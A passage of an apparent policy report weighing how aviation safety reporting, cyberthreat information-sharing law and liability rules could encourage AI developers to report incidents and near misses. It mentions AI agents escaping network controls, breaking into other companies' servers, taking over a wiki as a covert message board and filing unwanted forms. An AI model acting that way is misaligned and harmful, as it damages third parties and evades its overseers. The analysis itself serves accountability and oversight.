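Airlines take a legal risk by keeping such reports, because a plaintiff may be able to obtain them. In a case over a 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal court in Florida gave American Airlines' safety reports a limited privilege. But in 2008, after a Comair crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court found no privilege for ASAP reports. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an October 2026 FAA order covering safety information that companies and industry groups share through the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, a partnership with the agency. The order generally exempts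 this information from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still ask for the company's copy.

### Southwest Airlines

The Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is the aviation program most like EPA's Audit Policy, because the company itself reports its violations. An airline receives a letter instead of a fine if it reports a violation before the FAA learns of it, stops it immediately and agrees to a lasting fix.

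In March 2007 Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks in the fuselages of 46 Boeing 737s. It should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but it flew them on 1,451 more flights over about a week. The FAA supervisor responsible for the airline's maintenance accepted the disclosure and let the flights continue. Six of the planes had cracks.

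Two of the FAA's own inspectors took the case to Congress, which held hearings in April 2008. By then the FAA had proposed a $10.2 million fine, which Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The disclosure had shielded the airline for about a year, even though the airline had broken the most important condition. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to have its inspectors verify that airlines carry out their promised fixes and check whether the same underlying problem had come up before.

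An AI developer might likewise report that its agents can escape through a gap in its network controls, receive a promise of leniency and keep running the agents. A safe harbor would need to require the developer to stop, and an official who does not depend on a good relationship with the company would need to check that it had.

### Pilots and AI developers

| | Pilots | AI developers | Developers' employees |
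|---|---|---|---|
| How many could report | Hundreds of thousands | Perhaps a dozen | Thousands |
| What they risk if nobody fixes the hazard | Their lives | Money and reputation | Usually little, directly |
| What they fear from reporting | Loss of a license | Lawsuits and rivals | Loss of a job |
| Whether removing names hides them | Usually | Rarely | From the public, but not always from the employer |

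Anonymity works for pilots because thousands of them fly similar planes into the same airports. A report that an AI agent had submitted 20 visa applications would stop being anonymous once the State Department traced the applications. NASA could describe a misleading flight chart without naming the airline or the aircraft model, but an account of an AI incident often makes little sense without details of the model, its task and its tools.

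Pilots' mistakes also often have witnesses. Bond told Congress that an observer or third party had reported six in ten of the ASRS incidents that involved human error. A pilot who strays from her altitude knows that a controller may already have noticed, so the strip is worth having. When an agent misbehaves inside a developer's test environment, often nobody outside the company can see it. ASAP's many sole-source reports suggest that people will also report what no one else saw, but their employers had agreed in advance not to punish them.

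The FAA's waiver would do little for an AI developer because it does not protect against lawsuits, the main cost of reporting in the hypothetical incident discussed earlier. It also excludes accidents, so it would not cover the most harmful AI incidents. Near misses fit better, since they seldom involve a victim who could sue or a violation that a regulator could punish, and other developers could learn from a short description of how far an agent got.

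Aviation relies on compulsion for serious events. Airlines must report accidents, and the NTSB can investigate without their consent. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a similar approach for AI. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a structured argument that the model does not endanger national security. The developer would have 24 hours to report any event that weakened a claim in the argument, and a government agency could investigate and require changes. Reportable events would include some near misses, but the proposal focuses on publicly released models, while many of the incidents of 2026 occurred in internal tests.

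Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both helping an industry learn and holding companies accountable, because the threat of a fine deters the candid reports that learning requires. They suggest separate systems. Companies could be required to report serious incidents to a regulator, and could voluntarily report near misses to an agency that cannot punish them. NIST already receives voluntary reports and does not regulate developers, so it could fill the role NASA has in handling pilots' reports.

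### Protecting the employee

ASRS and ASAP get most of their reports from individuals, so an AI developer's employees resemble pilots more closely than the developer itself does. An engineer who reports a failed safeguard does not have to weigh the benefit of reporting it against the company's risk of being sued, although one who owns shares in the company has some financial interest in keeping its secrets. There are also enough engineers that a report need not identify its writer to the public.

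AI engineers would need different protection from pilots. They have no federal license, so a government agency has no sanction to waive. But their employer can fire them and may be able to sue them for breaking a confidentiality agreement. They would need a law that prohibits retaliation and overrides such agreements for reports to a designated agency. Removing names from reports would also protect them less reliably than it protects pilots, because a manager may know that only five people saw a particular log.

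California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel for reports. But an engineer who reports that a network block stopped an agent, with no harm done, may not be describing a violation or a substantial danger. The law is therefore least likely to protect reports of near misses, the kind that ASRS collects by the thousand. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover more of the industry's workers but also focuses on violations and dangers.

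Congress could instead adapt ASAP. Developers would agree not to punish employees for good-faith reports of near misses, and a committee would review the reports, with one member from the company, one from NIST and one chosen by the staff. The agency could accept a use restriction like the FAA's, which would give managers less reason to hunt for the person who wrote a report. Engineers would still lack one incentive that ASRS gives pilots, who may save their licenses by reporting a mistake. An engineer would gain only an assurance of being no worse off for reporting.

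## Did legal protection get companies to share cyberthreat information?

A hacked company learns things that other companies could use, such as the address of the attackers' server or the flaw that let them in. Before 2015, its lawyers had reasons not to share this information. *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, explains that a company reporting a weakness risked exposing proprietary information to competitors, inviting antitrust scrutiny or facing shareholder lawsuits. AI developers have much the same worries. Congress tried to remove the legal risks of sharing cyberthreat information with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015.

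### What the Act protects

The Act covers two kinds of information. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of defeating a security control, a vulnerability, or the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure is anything that detects, prevents or mitigates a threat, such as a filter that blocks a fraudulent email. A company may share either one with other companies or with the government for a "cybersecurity purpose". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the Act defines this purpose broadly, as protecting an information system from a threat or vulnerability. Before sharing, the company must remove personal information not directly related to the threat.

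A company that follows these rules receives several protections:

- nobody can sue it for sharing the information, or for monitoring its own network to find it;
- exchanging the information with a rival does not violate antitrust law;
- the public cannot obtain the information through federal or state records requests;
- regulators may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities;
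- sharing does not waive legal privilege or ownership of proprietary information.

The fourth protection limits how the government may use shared information, with some exceptions. Regulators may use it when they write new security rules, and prosecutors may use it against certain crimes, including identity theft and espionage. Senior prosecutors could not recall a case in which such information had served as evidence, according to the Intelligence Community OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), a review by the inspectors general of seven agencies. This is only mildly reassuring for a company that shares, because the Justice Department doesn't count such cases and those crimes are mostly ones that attackers commit.

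The immunity from lawsuits covers sharing information about a breach, not the breach itself. If a hospital loses its patient records and tells other hospitals how the thieves got in, patients cannot sue it for sending the warning, but they can still sue it for poor security. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for health organizations, told Infosecurity Magazine (*CISA 2015 Receives Extension, Offering Brief Relief for Cyber Information Sharing*) that companies' lawyers fear details of an incident could help a class action. He wants Congress to protect incident information more explicitly. In the hypothetical AI case, immunity of the 2015 kind would remove little of the $20 million in added lawsuit exposure, since the plaintiffs would be suing over the incident.

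### The government's own system

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) built a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing to receive and pass on indicators. CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, runs it. Participants sign an agreement and connect a server, and their machines then exchange indicators with the government's in real time. The table uses figures from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the DHS Office of Inspector General.

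| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The Act's protections did not change during these years, so they cannot explain either the growth or the collapse. Most of the 93% fall in indicators between 2020 and 2022 happened because a federal agency, not a company, stopped taking part. The agency had supplied about 9 million indicators and left because of what the inspector general, quoted in The Record, called "unspecified security concerns" about moving data into the system. The recovery in 2024 also came mostly from one participant, a private cybersecurity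 platform that joined that March and added more than 4 million items to each of the two main collections, which leaves at most 2.3 million from everyone else.

The number of participants, a better measure of companies' interest, also fell. Between 2020 and 2023, the service lost more than two-thirds of its participants outside the federal government. The inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants. The quality of the information probably mattered as well. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress in improving it, and the 2025 joint review collected further complaints. Commerce Department officials said many indicators lacked the context needed to tell whether they were still relevant. A Treasury security center reported receiving information from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Energy Department described "information-sharing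 fatigue" among companies that received too many indicators.

Some participants find the service useful, but it is hard to know how many. The inspector general asked 135 participants for their views, and the ten that replied, all from the private sector, found it useful. The service costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants in 2024.

Even the participant count overstates how many companies disclose anything, because a company can join only to receive information. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal for AI, only developers that contribute their own reports would receive others' reports. The system would still depend on a few large suppliers, because there are perhaps a dozen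 frontier developers in all, and the others would notice at once if one that supplied a third of the reports left.

### Sharing that the government does not count

The Act's defenders say that figures on sharing with DHS are the wrong way to judge it. AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the Act as a framework that lets companies share information responsibly without fear of legal repercussions. Companies can use it without sending anything to DHS. CNAS credits the Act with the growth of information sharing and analysis centers, in which companies from one industry exchange warnings with each other and with agencies. It also cites a March 2025 letter in which associations of bankers, electric utilities and technology companies told Congress that the law had "meaningfully improved" the speed of their response to large incidents.

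The inspectors general confirm that much of the sharing happens through other channels. The Energy Department places sharing devices at the edge of companies' networks, defense contractors have their own portal, and the FBI exchanges indicators during investigations. Sharing through one automated service could therefore fall while total sharing stayed the same or even rose.

Banks were warning each other about cyberthreats fifteen years before Congress gave them immunity in 2015. In May 2000, according to CNAS, a financial industry group knew about the ILOVEYOU virus hours before the government did and did not directly alert the relevant agencies. That episode also supports the case for better links to the government. Nobody has published a count of private exchanges before and after 2015. The claim that the 2015 law increased them comes mainly from participants, who are well placed to know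 but also want Congress to renew the law.

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyberthreat information was unlikely to break antitrust law. Congress later turned that assurance into an antitrust exemption, which also blocks private antitrust suits. More than nine years later, the Justice Department told the inspectors general that some companies still believed sharing could raise antitrust issues, and that some feared business and regulatory consequences if they cooperated with law enforcement. Either the companies' lawyers were very cautious, or the exemption doesn't cover everything the companies want to discuss.

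Two AI developers could safely tell each other about a security flaw in testing software they both use, and how to fix it. But if they also agreed to delay their next models until both had fixed the flaw, the antitrust exemption would probably not protect them, because they would be jointly deciding when to sell products. The exemption also does not cover exchanging prices, customer lists or plans for future competition.

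### What happened when the law lapsed

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and has since let its protections lapse twice, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and from January 31 to February 3, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Congress then extended them through September 2026. A law approved on September 2 extended them again, to December 11, 2026, as EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reported. They will lapse a third time on that date unless Congress renews them.

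The dispute over renewing the Act is mostly about social media speech, not cyberthreat sharing. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for the law, will accept a long renewal only with a provision that bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The House's annual defense bill would extend the Act by ten years, but the Senate's would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reported that 35 business groups had asked the negotiators to keep the House version. The Trump administration's senior cyber officials also want a straightforward extension.

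The Act's six-week lapse in 2025 was the closest thing to a direct test of it. Sharing was still legal, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explained, but the Act no longer protected new sharing. A congressional staffer quoted by CNAS had predicted that expiry would cut the flow of threat information by "maybe" 80 to 90%.

The actual effect seems to have been smaller. Weiss told Infosecurity Magazine that the lapse had almost no effect on sharing among Health-ISAC's members, which had been growing steadily for years. "The real hit," he said, was in organizations' willingness to share with the federal government. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat intelligence, described the following year similarly. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said he had not seen "too much change" without a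 long-term renewal, though the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

These are two people's impressions, with no counts to support them, and several other things changed at the same time. The first lapse coincided with a government shutdown. CISA had been losing staff, and Weiss had complained in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that the remaining officials took part less. Having fewer familiar contacts would make companies less willing to call the government, whatever the law provided. Companies might also have expected Congress to restore the protections soon, and one Senate bill would have made them retroactive. The staffer's forecast may still hold for an expiry that everyone believed was permanent.

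The split that Weiss describes is still plausible. Members of an established group kept their contracts, habits and trusted colleagues when the legal protections expired on September 30, but reporting to the government carries different risks. A former CISA official told MeriTalk that during the lapse, companies with new incidents would have to consult their lawyers about public-records requests and law enforcement before sharing. If AI developers behave the same way, their existing exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum need legal protection less than reports to a federal agency do. Daniel's point about newcomers also applies, because almost all participants in an AI reporting system would be new to it.

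### A duty to report that also protects the report

In 2022 Congress stopped relying on voluntary reports for the most serious attacks. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require many companies in fields such as energy, banking and health care to tell CISA about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and to report a ransom payment within 24 hours. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a substantive change in approach, which the government made to get a more complete picture of attacks across the country.

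CIRCIA shields a company's incident report more thoroughly than the 2015 Act does. Nobody can sue the company for filing it, and the public cannot request it. Regulators generally may not base enforcement on information they obtained only through the report. Courts may not admit the report as evidence, and plaintiffs cannot demand it or any draft the company wrote solely to prepare it. If a bank reports a theft of customer data, its customers' lawyers can still obtain the server logs and the engineers' ordinary emails, but not the report it wrote for CISA. Companies that voluntarily report lesser incidents receive the same protections.

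A company that does not report an incident loses much of this protection. CISA can ask the company for information and then issue a subpoena, and it may share the subpoenaed information with regulators and prosecutors. The company therefore has a reason to report the incident before CISA hears about it from someone else.

In the hypothetical AI case, confidentiality alone could make reporting worthwhile if the chance of the report getting out was below 0.5%. A statute like CIRCIA would bring the risk closer to that figure than an agency's promise could. It would do so partly by keeping the incident from people who might have a claim against the developer, so a legislature would have to decide whether they should learn about it some other way. State laws already require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose, but no general law requires a developer to tell someone that an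 AI agent has interfered with their website.

Congress passed CIRCIA more than four years ago, but the law has produced no evidence yet about how well this works, because companies don't have to file reports until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organizations. The agency missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version, which has been under review at the White House since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times.

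### State laws that reward good security

Some states have used legal protection to encourage companies to improve their security before an attack. An Ohio law that took effect in November 2018 gives a business a defense against claims that its poor security led to a data breach if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. The defense covers tort claims only, so a customer could still sue for breach of contract. Utah and Iowa later created similar defenses. Connecticut instead protects companies that follow a standard from punitive damages, and since 2025 Texas has done the same for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024, partly because he thought it could leave consumers' data less secure.

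There is little evidence of how many companies use these laws. Businesses don't register for the defense, so states have no registrations to count. Courts appear to have published few if any rulings applying it, perhaps because breach lawsuits often end in settlement or early dismissal. Many companies also follow security standards because their insurers or large customers require it, so a survey that found more Ohio businesses had adopted a standard since 2018 would not show whether the law was the reason.

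None of these laws rewards disclosure, because a company earns the defense with its security program, whether or not it tells other companies about an attack. A company that looks for weaknesses also creates a record of having known about them. Utah's version does address this problem, which AI developers share. A Utah company loses the defense if it had actual notice of a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and then suffered a breach as a result. But under the statute, a risk assessment meant to improve security does not count as actual notice. An AI law could treat evaluations the same way, so that running a test would not by itself weaken a developer's legal position. It would need some limit, though, or a developer could find a grave danger in an evaluation, do nothing and keep its protection.

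Texas has applied the approach to AI. The state's AI act gives companies a defense for violations they find through their own testing. The defense also covers violations a company finds in an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI.

### Does cyber law cover AI incidents?

The 2015 Act does not mention AI, and neither does the guidance that DHS updated in November 2025. CNAS thinks the existing protections may cover some sharing of information about AI, but that companies can't be sure how much. Daniel, who also co-wrote the commentary, told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the current definitions cover "a lot of what we need for AI", but he would still like Congress to update them. According to Bureaucracy Times, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in November 2026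 that experts see uncertainty about liability as a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools.

Whether the statute covers an AI event depends largely on its definition of a cybersecurity threat. The statute defines this as an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. The definition contains no explicit requirement that a human take the action. The table shows how it might apply to several kinds of AI event, though no court has tested these readings.

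| Event | Could a developer share it under the Act? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal a model's weights | Yes | Their methods and a description of what they took are threat indicators |
| Criminals use a model to attack a company | Mostly | The attack methods qualify, but the developer may have to remove details about users |
| A user jailbreaks a model | Unclear | The safeguard may protect against dangerous answers, not against harm to a computer system |
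| A rival trains its own model on another's answers | Unclear | The definition leaves out actions that only violate consumer terms of service |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers during a test | Partly | The flaw and the method qualify, but an account of why the agent did it may not |
| An agent sends a false tip or files unwanted forms | Probably not | It used a public website as any visitor could |
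| A model does badly on a safety evaluation | Probably not | The result describes a model, not a threat to a particular system |

Both CNAS and Daniel give the fourth case, which the industry calls distillation, as their example of something Congress should add. Developers have an interest in sharing information about it because the rival is taking something from them. They have less to gain if Congress adds the last three cases, which involve embarrassing facts about their own models.

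The Act would protect only some of what OpenAI might disclose about its July 2026 incident. OpenAI's models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems, according to EconoTimes. Under the Act, Hugging Face could share the intruder's methods as it could after any other break-in, and OpenAI could probably share the flaws its models exploited. But the Act protects only information necessary to describe or identify the threat. Another developer would also want to know what task the models had received, how they had been trained and whether a monitor had raised an alarm, and a cautious lawyer might advise OpenAI to leave all of that out. The Act also would not protect OpenAI if Hugging Face sued over the intrusion itself.

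CIRCIA has a similar limit, because it puts the duty to report an incident on the organization that suffers it. Under the proposed rule, a large AI developer would probably have to report a serious compromise of its own systems, perhaps including one that its own model caused. If the model harmed only an outside company, any duty to report would fall on that company, which might not know that an AI agent was responsible or whose it was.

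The Trump administration's AI Action Plan relies on this body of law. It calls for an AI information sharing and analysis center and for sharing known AI vulnerabilities through existing channels, which CNAS points out depend on the 2015 Act. Senators Gary Peters and Mike Rounds have proposed extending the Act for ten years without changes. Companies would then know how long the protection lasts, but a developer whose agent had misbehaved without any attacker would still not know whether it applied. Daniel prefers a shorter renewal of the current text, which would give Congress time to write new definitions. If those definitions included the control incidents and near misses that NIST and its partner agencies described in October 2026, developers would have the same protection when they tell each other about a failed safeguard as they have when they warn of a hacker.

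## Does protection from lawsuits make firms more candid or less careful?

Lawsuits compensate victims and give a company a reason to prevent harm, because it has to pay for the harm it causes. They also give it a reason to keep quiet about harm that nobody has traced to it. Civil immunity weakens both incentives. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes liability as a "stick" and immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. The group writes that immunity, in principle, encourages companies to be fully open about their practices. Critics object that immunity also makes companies less careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss.

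How careful lawsuits make a developer depends on how often victims find out whom to sue. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of an incident that does $20 million of damage to another company, and a safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard prevents an average of $2 million of damage a year, so a developer that always had to pay for the damage would spend up to $2 million a year on it. If the victim has only a 10% chance of finding out whom to sue, the developer expects to pay $2 million per incident and would spend no more than $200,000 a year. With full immunity, the threat of lawsuits would give it no reason to buy the safeguard.

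In this example, secrecy has already removed nine-tenths of the deterrent, and immunity would remove the rest. A rule that exposed incidents but left victims free to sue would make developers more careful than they are now, but it would be hard to get them to report under it.

### What lawyers do after a data breach

The best evidence that lawsuits suppress candor comes from companies that have been hacked. These companies increasingly call a lawyer before calling a security firm or their insurer, as Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods observed in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response* (2022). The lawyer, who may advertise as a "breach coach", then coordinates everyone else.

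Companies do this largely to keep the findings confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and work product immunity protects material prepared for a lawsuit. A plaintiff may be able to obtain a report from investigators the company hired to find out how the thieves got in, but the report may stay confidential if the company's lawyer hired them to help prepare a defense.

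In a later article, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) found that lawyers protect confidentiality by "limiting and shaping the documentation" that a company's staff and consultants produce, according to GCN (2022), a news site for state and local officials. This often weakens the long-term security of the lawyers' own clients and of society.

Schwarcz, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, lists the factors courts consider when deciding whether an investigation is privileged, such as whether an outside lawyer hired and supervised the investigators, who paid them, and whether they worked with anyone besides the lawyer. Some companies therefore run two investigations, with one consultant helping to repair the network and another working only with the lawyers. The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, describes three cases in which courts upheld privilege,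 including one over a breach at the retailer Target. In all three, the lawyers' consultants did not share their work with the company's own response team, which had to fix the problem without their findings.

The amount of useful information this suppresses is harder to estimate. For *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about how insurers and lawyers influence the response to a breach. Interviews can show how lawyers restrict documents, but not how many warnings would otherwise have reached other companies. In 2022, Schwarcz and colleagues were themselves unsure how much concern for privilege changed investigations.

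AI developers have at least as much reason to let lawyers control an investigation. A hacked company is usually a victim as well as a possible defendant, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's network may be the only party a court could hold responsible. But the engineers who need to repair the safeguard may then receive only part of the findings. Immunity would remove most of the reason for giving lawyers control. A use restriction that protected only the final report to the government would not, because plaintiffs could still demand the internal notes behind it.

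Congress has also passed laws meant to make companies more willing to disclose information. In 1995 it created a securities safe harbor for forecasts, and in 1998 it passed a disclosure act for the Year 2000 computer problem. Both are imperfect precedents for AI incident reports. Studies of forecasts, such as Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson's study of technology firms after the 1995 law, can measure whether companies say more about their prospects. Companies often want investors to hear about those, but few want anyone to hear about their failures. The Year 2000 problem affected many companies at once, so admitting to it did not make a company look worse than its rivals. The 1998 act is therefore a closer precedent for sharing jailbreaks than for a developer's admission that it failed to monitor its own agents.

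### The case against a "liability shield"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued against immunity in September 2026, telling the House Financial Services Committee that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Wright, 2026, *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*). A week later he told CNBC that the labs were warning of a 10% chance of destroying the world while asking the government for a liability shield, which he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). He also said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face.

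Bessent conflated two kinds of protection. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just published an essay asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" between leading developers. Wright describes this as an antitrust waiver. Such a waiver could let developers coordinate in ways that hurt their customers, which is a reasonable objection, but it would not prevent Hugging Face from suing OpenAI. Bessent's argument applies better to the Illinois bill that OpenAI had supported, which would have barred claims over the largest disasters.

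Several members of Congress want to make lawsuits easier. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said at a September 30 hearing that if a recklessly made AI product shuts down a bank or crashes a hospital's emergency room, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". His bill would make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, co-sponsors the bill, which covers both civil and criminal liability for hacking incidents.

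Hawley had also joined Senator Dick Durbin in proposing the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products so that people could bring product liability claims. Durbin said it would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on October 7. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, she introduced a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, meant to hold developers "accountable for harms caused by their agents". The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame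 unclear*, a developer would be responsible even if it had taken reasonable care, a standard lawyers call strict liability.

The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, has written two model bills for state legislatures. One, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A victim would have to prove that the model was defective, and the court would consider the developer's testing, monitoring and safeguards. The victim could collect full damages from any developer, distributor or business user whose conduct was a direct enough cause of the harm, leaving the defendants to divide the cost among themselves. A developer could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

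The second bill makes developers strictly liable for catastrophes. The table compares all these approaches with the Illinois bill.

| Proposal | When the developer would have to pay |
|---|---|
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | It designed an agent recklessly and the agent hacked someone |
| CLAIM Act draft | Its agent harmed a third party, even if the developer was careful |
| Model product liability bill | Its model was defective and caused harm |
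| Model catastrophic harm bill | Its model caused a catastrophe, even if the developer was careful |
| Illinois's SB 3444 | It caused a catastrophe intentionally or recklessly, or failed to publish the required documents |

The institute's bill and the Illinois bill use almost the same thresholds for opposite purposes. Both start at $1 billion in property damage or about 100 deaths, although the institute's bill also counts 500 serious injuries or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. In the earlier example of $1.1 billion in damage to a city's water system, the developer could owe the city nothing under the Illinois bill and the full amount under the institute's.

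The Future of Life Institute argues for strict liability mainly on the grounds that developers keep the evidence about training and safety choices inside their own labs. "Victims can't prove what they can't see," according to its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Strict liability lets victims win without that evidence.

A memo showing that someone switched off an alarm can decide a negligence case, but under strict liability the victim doesn't need to prove carelessness. Engineers could therefore write more freely about the causes of an incident that everyone already attributes to their company. The developer would also have an even stronger reason to hide an incident that nobody has traced to it, because proof of the connection alone could make the company liable.

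### Lawsuits as a source of disclosure

Opponents of immunity also argue that lawsuits uncover information that companies would never volunteer. During discovery, a stage before trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses under oath. A developer chooses what goes into a system card, but a plaintiff's lawyers can ask for internal emails, failed test runs and logs. Immunity would prevent this whenever it led a court to dismiss a case before discovery.

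Discovery is slow and helps only people who know whom to sue. If an AI agent corrupts a company's records and the company blames its own software, there will be no lawsuit and no discovery. A settlement can also end a case before the evidence comes out at trial. In the Character Technologies case over a teenager's suicide, the court ruled that a chatbot app could count as a product, according to the UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, but the parties later settled. The threat of discovery can also encourage a company to keep fewer records.

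The institute's product liability bill addresses that last problem. A developer would have to keep logs, test results and incident reports for at least six years after it deployed or released a model. If it failed to produce them, the court could assume they would have supported the plaintiff. Suppose a plaintiff has a 50% chance of winning without the logs, and a 90% chance if the logs show that the developer ignored an alarm. Today the developer may gain by not keeping logs. If the court assumes that missing logs would have shown an ignored alarm, the plaintiff's chance is about 90% either way, and the developer gains nothing by not keeping them.

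The bill also gives developers a direct reason to disclose risks. A court could find a model defective if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and failed to warn users adequately. A developer that discovers a dangerous failure would therefore reduce its risk of liability by telling its customers promptly, and a developer that never looked for failures could not use that as an excuse. However, developers would have to warn only those who distribute or use the model, not the public or bystanders such as Hugging Face or the Philadelphia police.

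*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that good documentation can protect a developer in court. American judges often ask whether a company acted reasonably, even if the rest of its industry did not. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owners at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that follows a recognized standard, such as NIST's risk management framework, and documents its work can use those records to show it took care.

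This argument holds for careful developers. A developer whose records show that it ignored a warning would be better off without them, and developers have to decide what to record before they know whether the records will help or hurt them. The model bill's rule on missing records would help here too, because keeping no records would no longer be the safe choice.

Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 without immunity, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not silence them completely. OpenAI admitted that its agents had taken over a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a nonpublic Australian Medicare portal. Google revealed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during testing in May. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists these alongside Anthropic's four cases of unauthorized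 access. Some of these incidents might have come out anyway, though, and nobody can compare them with what the developers kept to themselves.

### The White House bets on lawsuits

By October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on liability instead of new safety rules. Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability law would work better, and the president said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) interpreted the Super Intelligence Force's October 9 demand for immediate disclosure as a sign that the administration had become more willing to use current law.

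This was a change of emphasis from an earlier federal framework, which, as summarized by The Fulcrum, warned Congress against open-ended liability and said that developers should not be responsible when a third party misuses their tools. The two positions can coexist if the administration distinguishes a criminal who misuses a model from an agent that misbehaves while its own developer is testing it, but federal law does not make that distinction.

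It is also unclear how much a developer would have to pay under existing law. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when no person told the agent to break in. Stanciuc reported that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for without anyone being liable under today's law. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was more optimistic about civil law. According to Roll Call, he told senators that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's powers against unfair and deceptive practices could adapt to AI, though he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability.

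If Weil is right, lawsuits currently do little to make developers careful about their own agents, and immunity would give them little reason to report problems. Both the deterrent and the reward are larger if Ohm is right. A developer that doesn't know who is right has to plan for reporting to be expensive. The administration is asking developers to disclose immediately, before they know what they will owe.

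### One incident under two kinds of protection

In the $20 million incident from the start of this section, an agent under test gets into another company's servers and corrupts its shipping records. The other company blames faulty software. The developer then finds the incident in its logs and considers whether to report it. The other company has a 10% chance of discovering the cause on its own. No regulator is seeking a fine, and the example leaves out legal fees and reputation.

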